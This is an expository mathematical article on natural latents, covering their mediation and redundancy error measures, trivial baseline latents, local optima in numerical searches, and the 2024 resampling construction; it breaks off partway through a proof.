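# Finding natural latents by numerically minimizing their mediation and redundancy errors

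## Natural latents and how their errors are measured

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything two observed quantities have in common, and that an observer can work out from either quantity alone. The idea comes from research on abstraction, which asks why different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Outside idealized cases, the two requirements hold only approximately, so each has an error, measured as a non-negative amount of information. On small probability tables, a computer can search for the variable with the smallest errors. Several researchers have run such searches to find natural latents and to test theorems about them.

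The usual illustration is a biased die. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, one of the posts that developed the theory, the die is rolled 1000 times to produce a batch X, then another 1000 times to produce a batch Y. The batches are correlated, since many sixes in X suggest a die that favors sixes, which will probably produce many in Y too. But if someone already knows the die's bias, X doesn't help them predict Y. This property is called mediation. Either batch alone also gives a good estimate of the bias, so someone who has seen X learns little more about it from Y. This property is called redundancy. The bias has both properties, at least approximately, so it is a natural latent of the two batches. The rolls need to be grouped into batches because a single roll reveals very little about the bias.

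The main reason to want such variables is translation. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but explain them with different internal variables. It concludes that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, given only that Bob's makes X and Y independent, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Because Bob's variable makes X and Y independent, it must contain any information present in both. Conversely, Bob could use X itself or Y itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure only if hers is a function of each. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell hope to apply the result to translation between the concepts of humans and AI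 systems, and to scientific concepts that need to survive a change of theory.

### Four measures of information

The error definitions use four standard quantities. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P[x] ln P[x], is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average, and it is symmetric in X and Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Λ), is the mutual information between X and Y given each value of a third variable Λ, averaged over those values. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P, and is zero only when the two are equal.

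With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, or 0.693 nats.

### The stochastic conditions

The joint distribution P[X,Y] of the observables is given and stays fixed. A latent Λ is any variable that a conditional distribution P[Λ|X,Y] adds to it. Λ may be a function of X and Y, or it may contain randomness of its own. A stochastic natural latent is one for which the joint distribution of all three variables comes close to each of these factorizations:

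- Mediation: P[X,Y,Λ] = P[Λ] P[X|Λ] P[Y|Λ]
- Redundancy with X known: P[X,Y,Λ] = P[X,Y] P[Λ|X]
- Redundancy with Y known: P[X,Y,Λ] = P[X,Y] P[Λ|Y]

Wentworth and Lorell measure the error of a factorization as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorized one. In all three cases this divergence reduces to a conditional mutual information. For mediation, the chain rule of probability gives P[X,Y,Λ] = P[Λ] P[X,Y|Λ]. The factor P[Λ] then cancels in the ratio of the two distributions, which leaves

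D = E[ ln ( P[X,Y|Λ] / (P[X|Λ] P[Y|Λ]) ) ] = I(X;Y|Λ).

For redundancy with X known, the true distribution is P[X,Y] P[Λ|X,Y]. This time P[X,Y] cancels:

D = E[ ln ( P[Λ|X,Y] / P[Λ|X] ) ] = H(Λ|X) − H(Λ|X,Y) = I(Λ;Y|X).

The error for the remaining condition is I(Λ;X|Y), obtained by exchanging X and Y. The mediation error measures the dependence between X and Y that remains after conditioning on Λ, and each redundancy error measures the information about Λ that one observable adds to the other. The stochastic total error is the sum of all three errors.

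For the die, the exact bias has a mediation error of zero, since the rolls are independent given the bias. Its redundancy errors, however, do not shrink as the batches grow. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works this out for a die with two outcomes, or a coin. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimated bias. Halving the variance of a roughly normal distribution removes ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, of uncertainty, whether each batch has a hundred rolls or a million. The qualifier "to reasonable precision" is needed because this extra information concerns the far decimal places of the bias, which hardly affect any prediction.

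The same post derives an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution:

I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information. The information that Λ has about the pair splits as I(Λ;X,Y) = I(Λ;X) + I(Λ;Y|X). The information that Λ and Y together have about X can be split in two ways, which gives I(X;Y) + I(Λ;X|Y) = I(Λ;X) + I(X;Y|Λ). Solving each equation for its redundancy error and adding the results cancels I(Λ;X). By the identity, if a latent mediates perfectly, its redundancy errors add up to the amount by which its information about the pair exceeds the information X and Y share. Perfect mediation is easy to achieve with a latent that contains too much information, and the redundancy errors penalize this excess.

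Work on natural latents repeatedly uses resampling. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, this means replacing Λ with a fresh draw from its distribution given one observable. Drawing from P[Λ|X], for example, makes the redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X) exactly zero.

### The deterministic conditions

A deterministic natural latent satisfies the same mediation condition but a stricter redundancy condition. Each observable alone must leave almost no uncertainty about Λ, so the redundancy errors become H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). Wentworth and Lorell derive these with the same KL method, by measuring how far two copies of Λ are from being independent given X. Since the copies always agree, the true distribution contains the factor P[Λ|X] once and the factorized one twice. The divergence is therefore the average of −ln P[Λ|X], which is H(Λ|X).

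The error H(Λ|X), measured in nats, is an upper bound on the probability that the best guess of Λ from X alone is wrong. If the error is 0.05, the best guess is right at least 95 percent of the time.

The deterministic conditions imply the stochastic ones because of the equation already used above,

I(Λ;Y|X) = H(Λ|X) − H(Λ|X,Y) ≤ H(Λ|X).

The gap between the two versions is H(Λ|X,Y), the uncertainty that remains about Λ when both X and Y are known. If Λ is a function of X and Y, the gap is zero and the stochastic and deterministic errors are equal. If Λ is a fair coin flip independent of X and Y, its stochastic redundancy errors are zero, because neither observable adds anything to the other's information about the flip, but its deterministic redundancy errors are 0.693 nats each. More generally, appending irrelevant noise to a good stochastic latent does not raise its stochastic errors,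 but it does raise its deterministic redundancy errors. A conjecture holds that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of comparable error exists too. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof in 2025 that turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

The exact bias of a die fails the deterministic conditions badly, because no finite number of rolls can determine a real number exactly. A rounded bias does better. Wentworth and Lorell compute an extreme case of rounding, in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1000 times and records only the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), then flips the same coin another 1000 times. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits (0.040 nats) of uncertainty about the median of the first. Nearly all of that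 uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, whose median is hard to predict. The median is therefore highly redundant, but it is a poor mediator, because coins that land heads 60 percent and 95 percent of the time have the same median and produce very different batches. Finer rounding lowers the mediation error but raises the redundancy errors, and this trade-off causes much of the difficulty in finding a deterministic latent.

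### Trivial latents and the scores they reach

Let X be a fair bit, and let Y equal X except with probability 0.1. The joint table then has 0.45 in each of the two cells where the bits agree and 0.05 in each of the others. Its information quantities in nats are

H(X|Y) = −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325

I(X;Y) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

Two kinds of latent exist for any pair of observables and can be written down without a search. The constant latent never varies, so each observable determines it perfectly. It accounts for none of the dependence between X and Y, so its only error here is a mediation error of I(X;Y) = 0.368. The copy latent equals X (or Y). A copy of X mediates perfectly because X and Y are independent given X. X also determines the copy, so the only error is a redundancy error of H(X|Y) = 0.325, the uncertainty about X that remains given Y. The table compares these with two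 other latents for the same pair.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, X known | Redundancy error, Y known | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Copy of Y | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Unrelated fair coin | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 1.754 |
| Whether X and Y agree | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.343 | 1.343 |

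(The redundancy columns give the stochastic errors.)

A search that returned a latent with a total error of 0.33 would thus have done no better than copying X. A much smaller error is not convincing by itself either. If Y differs from X with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the copy latent scores 0.056. If it differs with probability 0.45, the bits are almost independent and the constant latent scores 0.005. Both latents satisfy the definition in these cases, as they should, because nearly identical observables share almost all their information and nearly independent ones share almost none. But these low scores reflect how strongly X and Y depend on each other, and are not evidence of an underlying concept like the bias that underlies the rolls.

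Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, a January 2026 post by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, state the general form. For any distribution of X and Y there is a deterministic latent whose error is at most

min[ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) ].

The three terms are the errors of the constant latent, the copy of X and the copy of Y. Since each of these latents has only one nonzero error, the bound applies to the total error as well as to the largest single error. I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) add up to H(X), so the smaller of them, and therefore the bound, is at most half of H(X). For two-valued X and Y, some trivial latent therefore always has a total error of at most 0.347 nats.

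A latent's total error is most informative when compared with this trivial bound for the same distribution. In the earlier example, a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, is flipped in two batches of 1000. The batches have a mutual information of roughly 2.7 nats, which is the total error of the constant latent. The copy latents have larger errors. The exact bias has a stochastic total error of about 0.69 nats, from two redundancy errors of 0.347. This is twice the total error of the copy latent in the two-bit example, even though the bias accounts for a great deal of shared structure and that copy accounts for none.

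Some latents do worse than the trivial ones. Alfred and Jeremy also consider latents that are arbitrary functions of the pair (X,Y). They correctly note that for any such latent, H(Λ|Y) is at most H(X|Y) and H(Λ|X) is at most H(Y|X). They also say that the mediation error is at most I(X;Y), the constant latent's error, but this does not hold in general. The last row of the table is a counterexample, in which the latent is whether the two bits agree. Given that latent, either bit determines the other, so the dependence between them rises from 0.368 to 0.693.

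Alfred and Jeremy report that in many of their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent had an error very close to the trivial bound. They suggest that the bound is "quite tight", though less so when the probabilities of the individual values are far from one half. A commenter on the post replied with a simple distribution for which the bound is useless. Let X and Y be strings of 2k bits whose first k bits are identical, with all other bits independent fair coin flips. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, even in the deterministic version, because each string contains it in full and the remaining halves are independent. But I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are each k bits. The constant latent misses the whole shared half, and a copy of either string includes k bits of private noise, so the gap between the trivial bound and the best achievable error grows without limit as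 k increases. Alfred and Jeremy accepted the point.

Their searches could easily have missed this, since the smallest case, k = 1, needs observables with four values each. Three values are enough for a different example. Suppose that half of the time X and Y are both 0, and that otherwise each is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. Whether the value is 0 is then an exact natural latent, while the trivial bound is 0.347 nats. Two-valued observables can't produce such an example, because an exact natural latent requires the observables to be independent given some feature that each of them determines, and the only features of a two-valued variable are a constant and the variable itself. The apparent tightness of the bound on two-by-two tables is therefore weak evidence about larger tables.

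## The function to be minimized and its local optima

When the table P[X,Y] is known exactly, finding the best latent means minimizing a function of finitely many probabilities. The unknowns are the entries P[λ|x,y], one for each value λ of the latent and each cell (x,y) of the table. Within a cell they are non-negative and sum to one. A two-by-two table with a two-valued latent therefore has four free numbers, and a three-by-three table with a three-valued latent has 18. To keep the entries valid during a search, an optimizer can work with unrestricted parameters θ and convert them with a softmax:

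P[λ|x,y] = exp θ(λ,x,y) / Σ exp θ(λ′,x,y), with the sum running over λ′.

The derivations below start from the definitions, not from published work on natural latents. Sources appear where a step uses a standard theorem or where other work is relevant to the result.

### The total error in terms of mutual information

The chain rule for mutual information gives each of the three errors in terms of what Λ tells about X, about Y and about the pair:

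- I(Λ;Y|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ)
- I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ)
- I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ)

Adding them gives the stochastic total error,

T = I(X;Y) + 3 I(X,Y;Λ) − 2 I(X;Λ) − 2 I(Y;Λ).

The first term doesn't depend on the latent. The second penalizes all the information Λ contains about the pair, and the last two reward the part of it that a single observable also carries. As a check, when Λ copies X for the symmetric bits with flip probability 0.1, the formula gives 0.368 + 3(0.693) − 2(0.693) − 2(0.368) = 0.325, which is H(X|Y), as it should be.

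Information theorists have studied the same quantities for other reasons. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Extended Gray–Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information*, analyze the set of all triples (I(X;Λ), I(Y;Λ), I(X,Y;Λ)) that some latent achieves, and give the same linear map from these triples to the three errors. They prove that the set is convex, but this does not imply that T is a convex function of the entries P[λ|x,y], which an optimizer adjusts.

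### Why the function is not convex

Each mutual information in the formula is convex in the entries. Beigi and Gohari (2016) prove in *Φ-Entropic Measures of Correlation* that, for a fixed function f of the data and a convex function Φ, the expected value of Φ(E[f|Λ]) is convex in the conditional distribution of Λ. Applying this lemma with Φ(t) = t ln t to the indicator function of each value of X and summing the results shows that I(X;Λ) is convex. The same argument works for Y and for the pair.

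T is therefore one convex function minus another, and such a difference can have several local minima. T is not convex for the symmetric bits. A latent that copies X has a total error of 0.325, as does one that copies X with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. Averaging their entries gives a latent that is a fair coin in every cell, with a total error of 0.368. If T were convex, this error would be at most 0.325.

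The non-convexity comes entirely from the mediation error. Each redundancy error is convex, since I(Λ;Y|X) is an average, over the values of X, of mutual informations that are each convex in the entries. When Alfred and Jeremy tried to bound the errors of a mixture of two latents, their convexity argument likewise covered both redundancy conditions but not mediation.

### The gradient and the fixed-point condition

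To differentiate T, write the information about the pair as

I(X,Y;Λ) = Σ P[x,y] P[λ|x,y] ln P[λ|x,y] − Σ P[λ] ln P[λ].

Raising the entry P[λ|x,y] by a small amount raises P[λ] by P[x,y] times that amount. The derivative of I(X,Y;Λ) is therefore P[x,y] (ln P[λ|x,y] − ln P[λ]), since the two constants from differentiating t ln t cancel. In the same way, the derivative of I(X;Λ) is P[x,y] (ln P[λ|x] − ln P[λ]), and similarly for Y. Combining them with weights 3, −2 and −2 gives

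∂T/∂P[λ|x,y] = P[x,y] · g(λ,x,y), where

g = 3 ln P[λ|x,y] + ln P[λ] − 2 ln P[λ|x] − 2 ln P[λ|y].

The entries of a cell must still sum to one, so an optimizer can only move probability from one value of Λ to another. At a stationary point with no zero entries, every such move has zero effect to first order, which means that g takes the same value for every λ within a cell. Solving for the entry gives the fixed-point condition

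P[λ|x,y] ∝ ( P[λ|x]² P[λ|y]² / P[λ] )^(1/3).

At an interior optimum, the latent's distribution given both observables is a normalized product of powers of its distributions given each observable alone. One way to search for a solution is to compute this product from the current distributions, use it as the new distribution given both observables, and repeat, though the derivation doesn't guarantee that each iteration lowers T.

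The condition does not guarantee a local minimum when some entries are zero. A copy of X satisfies it, because the right-hand side is zero wherever P[λ|x] is zero, but the copy is not a local minimum of T unless Y determines X. If Y does not determine X, there is a cell (x,y) and another value x′ that can also occur with y. Suppose the latent reports x′ instead of x in that cell with a small probability ε. The term 3 I(X,Y;Λ) then contributes 3 P[x,y] ε ln ε to the change in T, and −2 I(X;Λ) contributes −2 P[x,y] ε ln ε. All other changes are at most proportional to ε, so for small enough ε the negative sum P[x,y] ε ln ε dominates and T decreases. For the symmetric bits, letting the copy of X report the wrong bit in 1 percent of the cases where X and Y disagree lowers the total error from 0.325 to 0.320.

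A softmax search can easily miss this improvement. The derivative of T with respect to θ(λ,x,y) is P[x,y] P[λ|x,y] times the difference between g and its average over the cell. As P[λ|x,y] approaches zero, so does this derivative, even though g goes to minus infinity. The search therefore slows down near a copy latent and can appear to have converged.

The deterministic total error equals T + 2 H(Λ|X,Y), and the extra term penalizes all randomness in the latent. The copy of X is now a strict local minimum for every table. Its mediation error is zero and can only rise. H(Λ|X) is also zero, and a perturbation of size ε raises it like −ε ln ε, at an infinite initial rate, while H(Λ|Y) can fall only at a finite rate. The constant latent is also a strict local minimum. If a new value of Λ appears with small probability m, both deterministic redundancy errors grow like −m ln m, but the mediation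 error can fall by at most I(X;Λ), which is of order m. A search for a deterministic latent can therefore end at a trivial latent for any table, and such a result is little evidence that no better latent exists.

### The constant latent to second order

A latent that is independent of X and Y, such as a fair coin, scores I(X;Y) on the stochastic errors, the same as a constant latent. If P[λ|x,y] = π(λ) in every cell and every π(λ) is positive, all four logarithms in g equal ln π(λ). Their coefficients, 3, 1, −2 and −2, sum to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero for every table. Whether a search can leave such a point depends on the second derivatives.

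Consider a nearby latent P[λ|x,y] = π(λ)(1 + ε f_λ(x,y)), where the average of f_λ over λ is zero in each cell. For small ε, a mutual information behaves like a variance. The second-order expansion in Beigi and Gohari, with Φ(t) = t ln t, gives I(X,Y;Λ) ≈ ½ε² Σ π(λ) Var f_λ. For I(X;Λ), the conditional mean E[f_λ|X] takes the place of f_λ, and likewise for Y. Hence

T ≈ I(X;Y) + ½ε² Σ π(λ) ( 3 Var f_λ − 2 Var E[f_λ|X] − 2 Var E[f_λ|Y] ).

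The sign of the bracket depends on how much of a function of the pair can be predicted from X alone and also from Y alone. This is measured by the maximal correlation ρ, the largest correlation coefficient between any function of X and any function of Y. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) reviews several ways to compute ρ. For finite tables, it is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries P[x,y]/√(P[x]P[y]). If either variable has two values, ρ² equals Σ P[x,y]²/(P[x]P[y]) − 1.

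Let f have mean zero, let a = E[f|X] and b = E[f|Y], and let S = Var a + Var b. Because a and b are conditional means of f, S equals E[f(a+b)], so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives S² ≤ Var f · Var(a+b). The correlation between a and b is at most ρ, which gives Var(a+b) ≤ (1+ρ)S. Together these yield S ≤ (1+ρ) Var f, and the bracket is at least

3 Var f − 2(1+ρ) Var f = (1 − 2ρ) Var f.

If ρ is below 1/2, this is positive unless f is constant. A constant f gives a flat direction, which changes the probabilities π(λ) but keeps Λ independent of the observables. Apart from these flat directions, the independent latent is a local minimum.

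If ρ is between 1/2 and 1, it is a saddle. Let u(X) and v(Y) be the most strongly correlated pair of functions with mean zero and variance one. Choosing f = u + v makes the bracket 2(1+ρ)(1−2ρ), which is negative, and choosing f = u − v makes it 2(1−ρ)(1+2ρ), which is positive. If ρ is exactly 1/2, the second-order terms don't determine whether it is a saddle.

The fixed-point iteration provides a check on this threshold. Near the independent latent, each pass multiplies a small perturbation in the direction u + v by 2(1+ρ)/3. This factor exceeds one exactly when ρ exceeds 1/2.

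Symmetric bits with flip probability q have ρ = 1 − 2q, so their threshold is q = 1/4. Alfred and Jeremy's numerical searches show a corresponding switch between constant and informative latents. At q = 0.1, ρ is 0.8 and the fair coin is a saddle point. An optimizer can leave it by biasing Λ toward the common value when X and Y agree, while keeping Λ fair when they disagree. A 60/40 bias already lowers the total error from 0.368 to 0.357.

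The information bottleneck, a method that compresses X while preserving information about Y, has the same difficulty. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) shows that the trivial representation is always a stationary point of the bottleneck objective, and uses the second variation to find conditions under which a better representation exists. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) extends the connection with maximal correlation to representations that already carry information.

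### When a local minimum is not the best latent

Passing the second-order test does not make the constant latent globally optimal. To see why, let Q_λ be the distribution of (X,Y) given Λ = λ. Each mutual information in T is an average of KL divergences, so

T = I(X;Y) + Σ P[λ] F(Q_λ),

where F(Q) = 3 D(Q[X,Y]‖P[X,Y]) − 2 D(Q[X]‖P[X]) − 2 D(Q[Y]‖P[Y]).

The second-order test checks F only for distributions Q close to P. A distant Q may have a negative F even if no nearby one does. A latent can then lower T by having a rare value, given which the distribution is Q. If that value has a small probability m, T changes by about m·F(Q), since the common value contributes only terms of order m².

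In a two-by-two example, X and Y each equal 1 with probability 0.01, and both equal 1 with probability 0.005. The maximal correlation is 0.495, so a fair coin narrowly passes the test, with a total error of 0.0176 nats. But the latent that records whether both variables are 1 has a total error of 0.0139. A random version, in which Λ is 1 half of the time when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise, lowers the total to 0.0123. The total error for this table therefore has at least two separate basins, and a search that starts close enough to the fair coin ends in the worse one. The deterministic case is similar, because the latent that records whether both variables are 1 is a function of X and Y, and its error of 0.0139 is below the 0.0176 of the best trivial latent.

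The same example shows why the expansion needed every π(λ) to be positive. If Λ is always 0, so that π(1) = 0, the fair coin's second-order test doesn't apply. Giving the value 1 a small probability when X and Y are both 1 lowers T immediately. Anantharam and colleagues found the same mistake, a Taylor expansion around a probability that could be zero, in a 1998 paper by Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover. The paper claimed that I(U;Y) is at most ρ² I(U;X) for any U depending on X alone. The counterexample is a channel with ρ² = 0.6 and a two-valued U for which I(U;Y)/I(U;X) is 0.611. The ratio approaches 0.632 as one value of U becomes rarer.

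There is also an exact global test. No latent beats the constant one if 3 I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ 2 I(X;Λ) + 2 I(Y;Λ) for every Λ. By a theorem of Chandra Nair that Beigi and Gohari restate, this holds exactly when

E[f(X)g(Y)] ≤ (E|f(X)|^(3/2))^(2/3) · (E|g(Y)|^(3/2))^(2/3)

for all functions f and g. The theorem also says that two-valued latents suffice to detect a failure. In the example above, let f and g each be 1 when their variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is 0.005 and the right-hand side is 0.0022, so the inequality fails.

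For symmetric bits, the local and global thresholds coincide. The proof uses a result by Yu (2022), in *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources*, which confirmed a conjecture that Gray and Wyner had made in 1974. Yu's theorem gives the smallest possible I(X,Y;Λ) when I(X;Λ) and I(Y;Λ) must reach given levels. Symmetric bits look the same if X and Y are exchanged, and the set of achievable triples is convex, so it is enough to consider latents with I(X;Λ) = I(Y;Λ). Write this common value as

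D(s) = ½[(1+s) ln(1+s) + (1−s) ln(1−s)] = s²/2 + s⁴/12 + s⁶/30 + …

For s² up to 1 − 2q, Yu's minimum is (1−q) D(s/(1−q)), which makes the lowest total error

I(X;Y) + 3(1−q) D(s/(1−q)) − 4 D(s).

In the power series of the sum of the last two terms, the coefficient of s² is ½(3/(1−q) − 4). It is non-negative exactly when q ≥ 1/4, and then all later coefficients are positive. For larger s, the mediation error has already reached zero and the total only increases. So when q ≥ 1/4, no latent of any size gives a lower total than the constant one. When q < 1/4, the s² coefficient is negative, so a small positive s lowers the total.

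### Relabelling and redundant values

Renaming the latent's values doesn't change any of the errors, so a latent with k distinguishable values has k! equally good versions, one for each ordering of the labels. These versions affect the search. Averaging their entries gives 1/k in every cell, so the uninformative latent lies in the middle of every such group. A softmax whose parameters all start near zero begins close to this point, where the gradient is nearly zero. The search can settle there if ρ is below 1/2, while if ρ is above 1/2 it starts slowly but eventually moves away. Larger random starting values and repeated runs reduce the risk of stopping too early.

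Splitting a value of Λ creates a different kind of duplicate. If an independent coin flip relabels Λ = 1 as "1a" or "1b", all three stochastic errors stay the same whatever the coin's bias. An optimizer with more values than it needs will therefore find continuous families of equally good latents.

The rare-event table shows that some local optima are not duplicates. Alfred and Jeremy report that their optimizer ran into many local optima, and that the problem quickly became much worse as the tables grew. A single run gives an upper bound on the lowest error but can't establish that the bound is tight.

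### Weights and Pareto-optimal latents

Giving the three errors equal weight is a choice. With weight w₀ on the mediation error, w₁ on I(Λ;Y|X) and w₂ on I(Λ;X|Y), the function becomes

w₀ I(X;Y) + (w₀+w₁+w₂) I(X,Y;Λ) − (w₀+w₁) I(X;Λ) − (w₀+w₂) I(Y;Λ).

The weights change which latents are local minima. If w₀ = 1 and both redundancy weights equal w, then by the second-order argument the constant latent stops being a local minimum at ρ = w/(1+w), where ρ is the table's maximal correlation. This threshold is 1/2 for equal weights, 3/4 if redundancy counts three times as much as mediation, and 1/5 if it counts a quarter as much.

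Many theorems about natural latents require each error to be at most some ε, so the largest of the three errors is the most direct quantity to minimize. The total is between one and three times the largest error, so a low total guarantees that every error is low. But the latent that minimizes the total may not minimize the largest error.

A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent lowers one of the three errors without raising another. A proof step in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* relied on the claim that every such latent minimizes some weighted sum of the errors. In *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) studied the set of achievable error triples together with all worse triples, which they called the "region of tension". They proved that this region is closed and convex,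 and that latents with |X||Y| + 2 values suffice to produce all of it. A convex set has a supporting plane at every boundary point, so the claim holds if some weights are allowed to be zero.

That provision matters even for the copy of X. The copy's only nonzero error is I(Λ;X|Y) = H(X|Y). By another of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's theorems, no latent for dependent bits can make this error smaller while keeping the other two at zero, so the copy is Pareto-optimal. But if w₂ is positive and Y doesn't determine X, a small random change to the copy changes the weighted sum by about w₂ P[x,y] ε ln ε, which is negative. The copy is therefore not a minimum for any set of strictly positive weights, and a search that varies only positive weights will never return it exactly.

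The optimizer can also miss latents that tie for the minimum. Suppose two latents minimize the same weighted sum of errors, and an independent coin flip decides which of them to use, with the outcome recorded as part of Λ. Each of the mixture's errors is the average of the two latents' errors, weighted by the coin's probabilities, so the mixture minimizes the sum too. Where the boundary of the region is flat, a range of trade-offs has the same score, and the optimizer returns one of them arbitrarily. Li and El Gamal break such ties for several classical quantities by adding a second stage. For example, when all the weight is on the two redundancy errors, the constant latent and every feature that X and Y both determine are minima, so a second criterion has to select the most informative of them.

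The convexity result assumes that Λ has enough values. Recording the coin in the mixture above requires extra values, so the set of achievable error triples may not be convex if Λ is limited to two. Some of the best two-valued latents may then lie on a non-convex part of the boundary, where minimizing a weighted sum cannot find them. For a single weighted sum, |X||Y| values always suffice (four for a two-by-two table), because the lowest achievable average of F can be reached with at most that many distributions Q_λ. Alfred and Jeremy's binary searches used two values, which Yu's theorem justifies for symmetric bits but not for two-by-two tables in general.

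## The 2024 resampling construction: a latent built without a search

When a numerical search finds no good latent, the optimizer may have stopped at a poor local optimum. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) avoids this problem by computing a latent from the distribution with a fixed formula. The paper also bounds how much worse this latent can be than any other, so if its errors are large, no latent has very small ones.

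### The earlier idea: redraw one variable at a time

The construction developed from a procedure in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022). Applied to the genomes of many people, the procedure discards one genome and draws a replacement from its probability distribution given all the others. At most positions the remaining genomes agree, so the replacement matches them. Where 10 percent of them have a mutation, the replacement has it with a probability of about 10 percent. The procedure keeps repeating this step, choosing a genome at random each time. What the genomes have in common survives because the remaining genomes always contain it, while the details of any one person's genome disappear. Wentworth defines the redundant information as the information about the initial values that remains in the final ones.

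This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians normally run so that the samples stop depending on the starting values. That is a problem for the definition, because with finitely many variables and no zero probabilities, the procedure eventually erases all information about the original values. Suppose X is a coin flip and Y is a written record of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original values by 0.8, so about 1 percent of it remains after 20 alternating redraws.

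Wentworth therefore considered infinitely many variables, but the result then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of resampling rounds goes to infinity first. In one of his examples, the variables are a stick's length and n noisy measurements of it. Each round of redrawing shifts the length by roughly σ/√n, where σ is the measurement noise, so after T rounds it has drifted by about σ√(T/n). Information about the original length survives if n is much larger than T and is lost if T is much larger than n. A commenter objected that the limiting process was not clearly defined, and that the argument did not show that the surviving information has a compact summary.

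### The construction

The 2024 version redraws every observable just once, so it needs no limit. For observables X₁, …, Xₙ, write X₋ᵢ for all of them except Xᵢ. The steps are:

1. For each i, take the distribution of Xᵢ given the actual values of X₋ᵢ.
2. Draw a new value Xᵢ′ from it. The draws are independent of one another, and each uses the original values of the other observables, never the redrawn ones.
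3. Use the full list X′ = (X₁′, …, Xₙ′) as the latent.

As a formula, the latent is defined by

P[X′ = x′ | X = x] = Π P[Xᵢ = xᵢ′ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ], with the product running over i.

For example, suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. We get X₁′ by sampling a bias from its distribution given the 1000 rolls in the other two batches, then simulating 500 rolls with that bias. We get X₂′ and X₃′ the same way, sampling a new bias each time. The latent is the list of all 1500 simulated rolls. It preserves a good estimate of the die's bias but replaces the particular sequence of rolls in each batch with unrelated noise.

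### Strong and weak redundancy

The redundancy condition generalizes to more than two observables in two ways. Weak redundancy requires that all observables but one give nearly the same information about Λ as the full set, so that I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) is small for every i. Strong redundancy requires this of each observable alone, so that I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) is small for every i. The bias of a die is only weakly redundant over 1000 single rolls, since any 999 of them estimate it almost as well as all 1000, but one roll gives very little information about it. The temperature of a bucket of water at equilibrium is strongly redundant, because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the bucket.

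Grouping the rolls into batches, as in the earlier die example, makes the bias close to strongly redundant. With two observables, the two redundancy conditions are identical, because "all but one" observable is one observable.

### The bound

Competitive optimality means that the constructed latent's errors are at most a fixed multiple of the errors of any other latent. The theorem assumes strong redundancy. Suppose that some latent Λ of three observables has a mediation error of at most ε_med, measured as the KL divergence from the true distribution to one in which all three are independent given Λ. Suppose also that each of its strong redundancy errors is at most ε_red. Then each strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

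9 ε_med + 7 ε_red,

and the dependence that remains between any one observable and the other two once X′ is known has the same bound. If all of Λ's errors are at most ε, those of X′ are at most 16ε.

The mediation half of the theorem follows from the way X′ is built. Since Xᵢ′ is drawn from the distribution of Xᵢ given X₋ᵢ, it tells exactly as much about X₋ᵢ as Xᵢ does. The information that Xᵢ and X′ together have about X₋ᵢ can be split in two ways:

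I(X₋ᵢ;Xᵢ) + I(X₋ᵢ;X′|Xᵢ) = I(X₋ᵢ;X′) + I(X₋ᵢ;Xᵢ|X′).

The term I(X₋ᵢ;X′) on the right is at least I(X₋ᵢ;Xᵢ), because X′ includes Xᵢ′. The mediation error I(X₋ᵢ;Xᵢ|X′) is therefore at most the redundancy error I(X₋ᵢ;X′|Xᵢ). This holds for every distribution and any number of observables.

For the redundancy errors, the post uses a diagram notation from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. In terms of mutual information, the proof has four steps:

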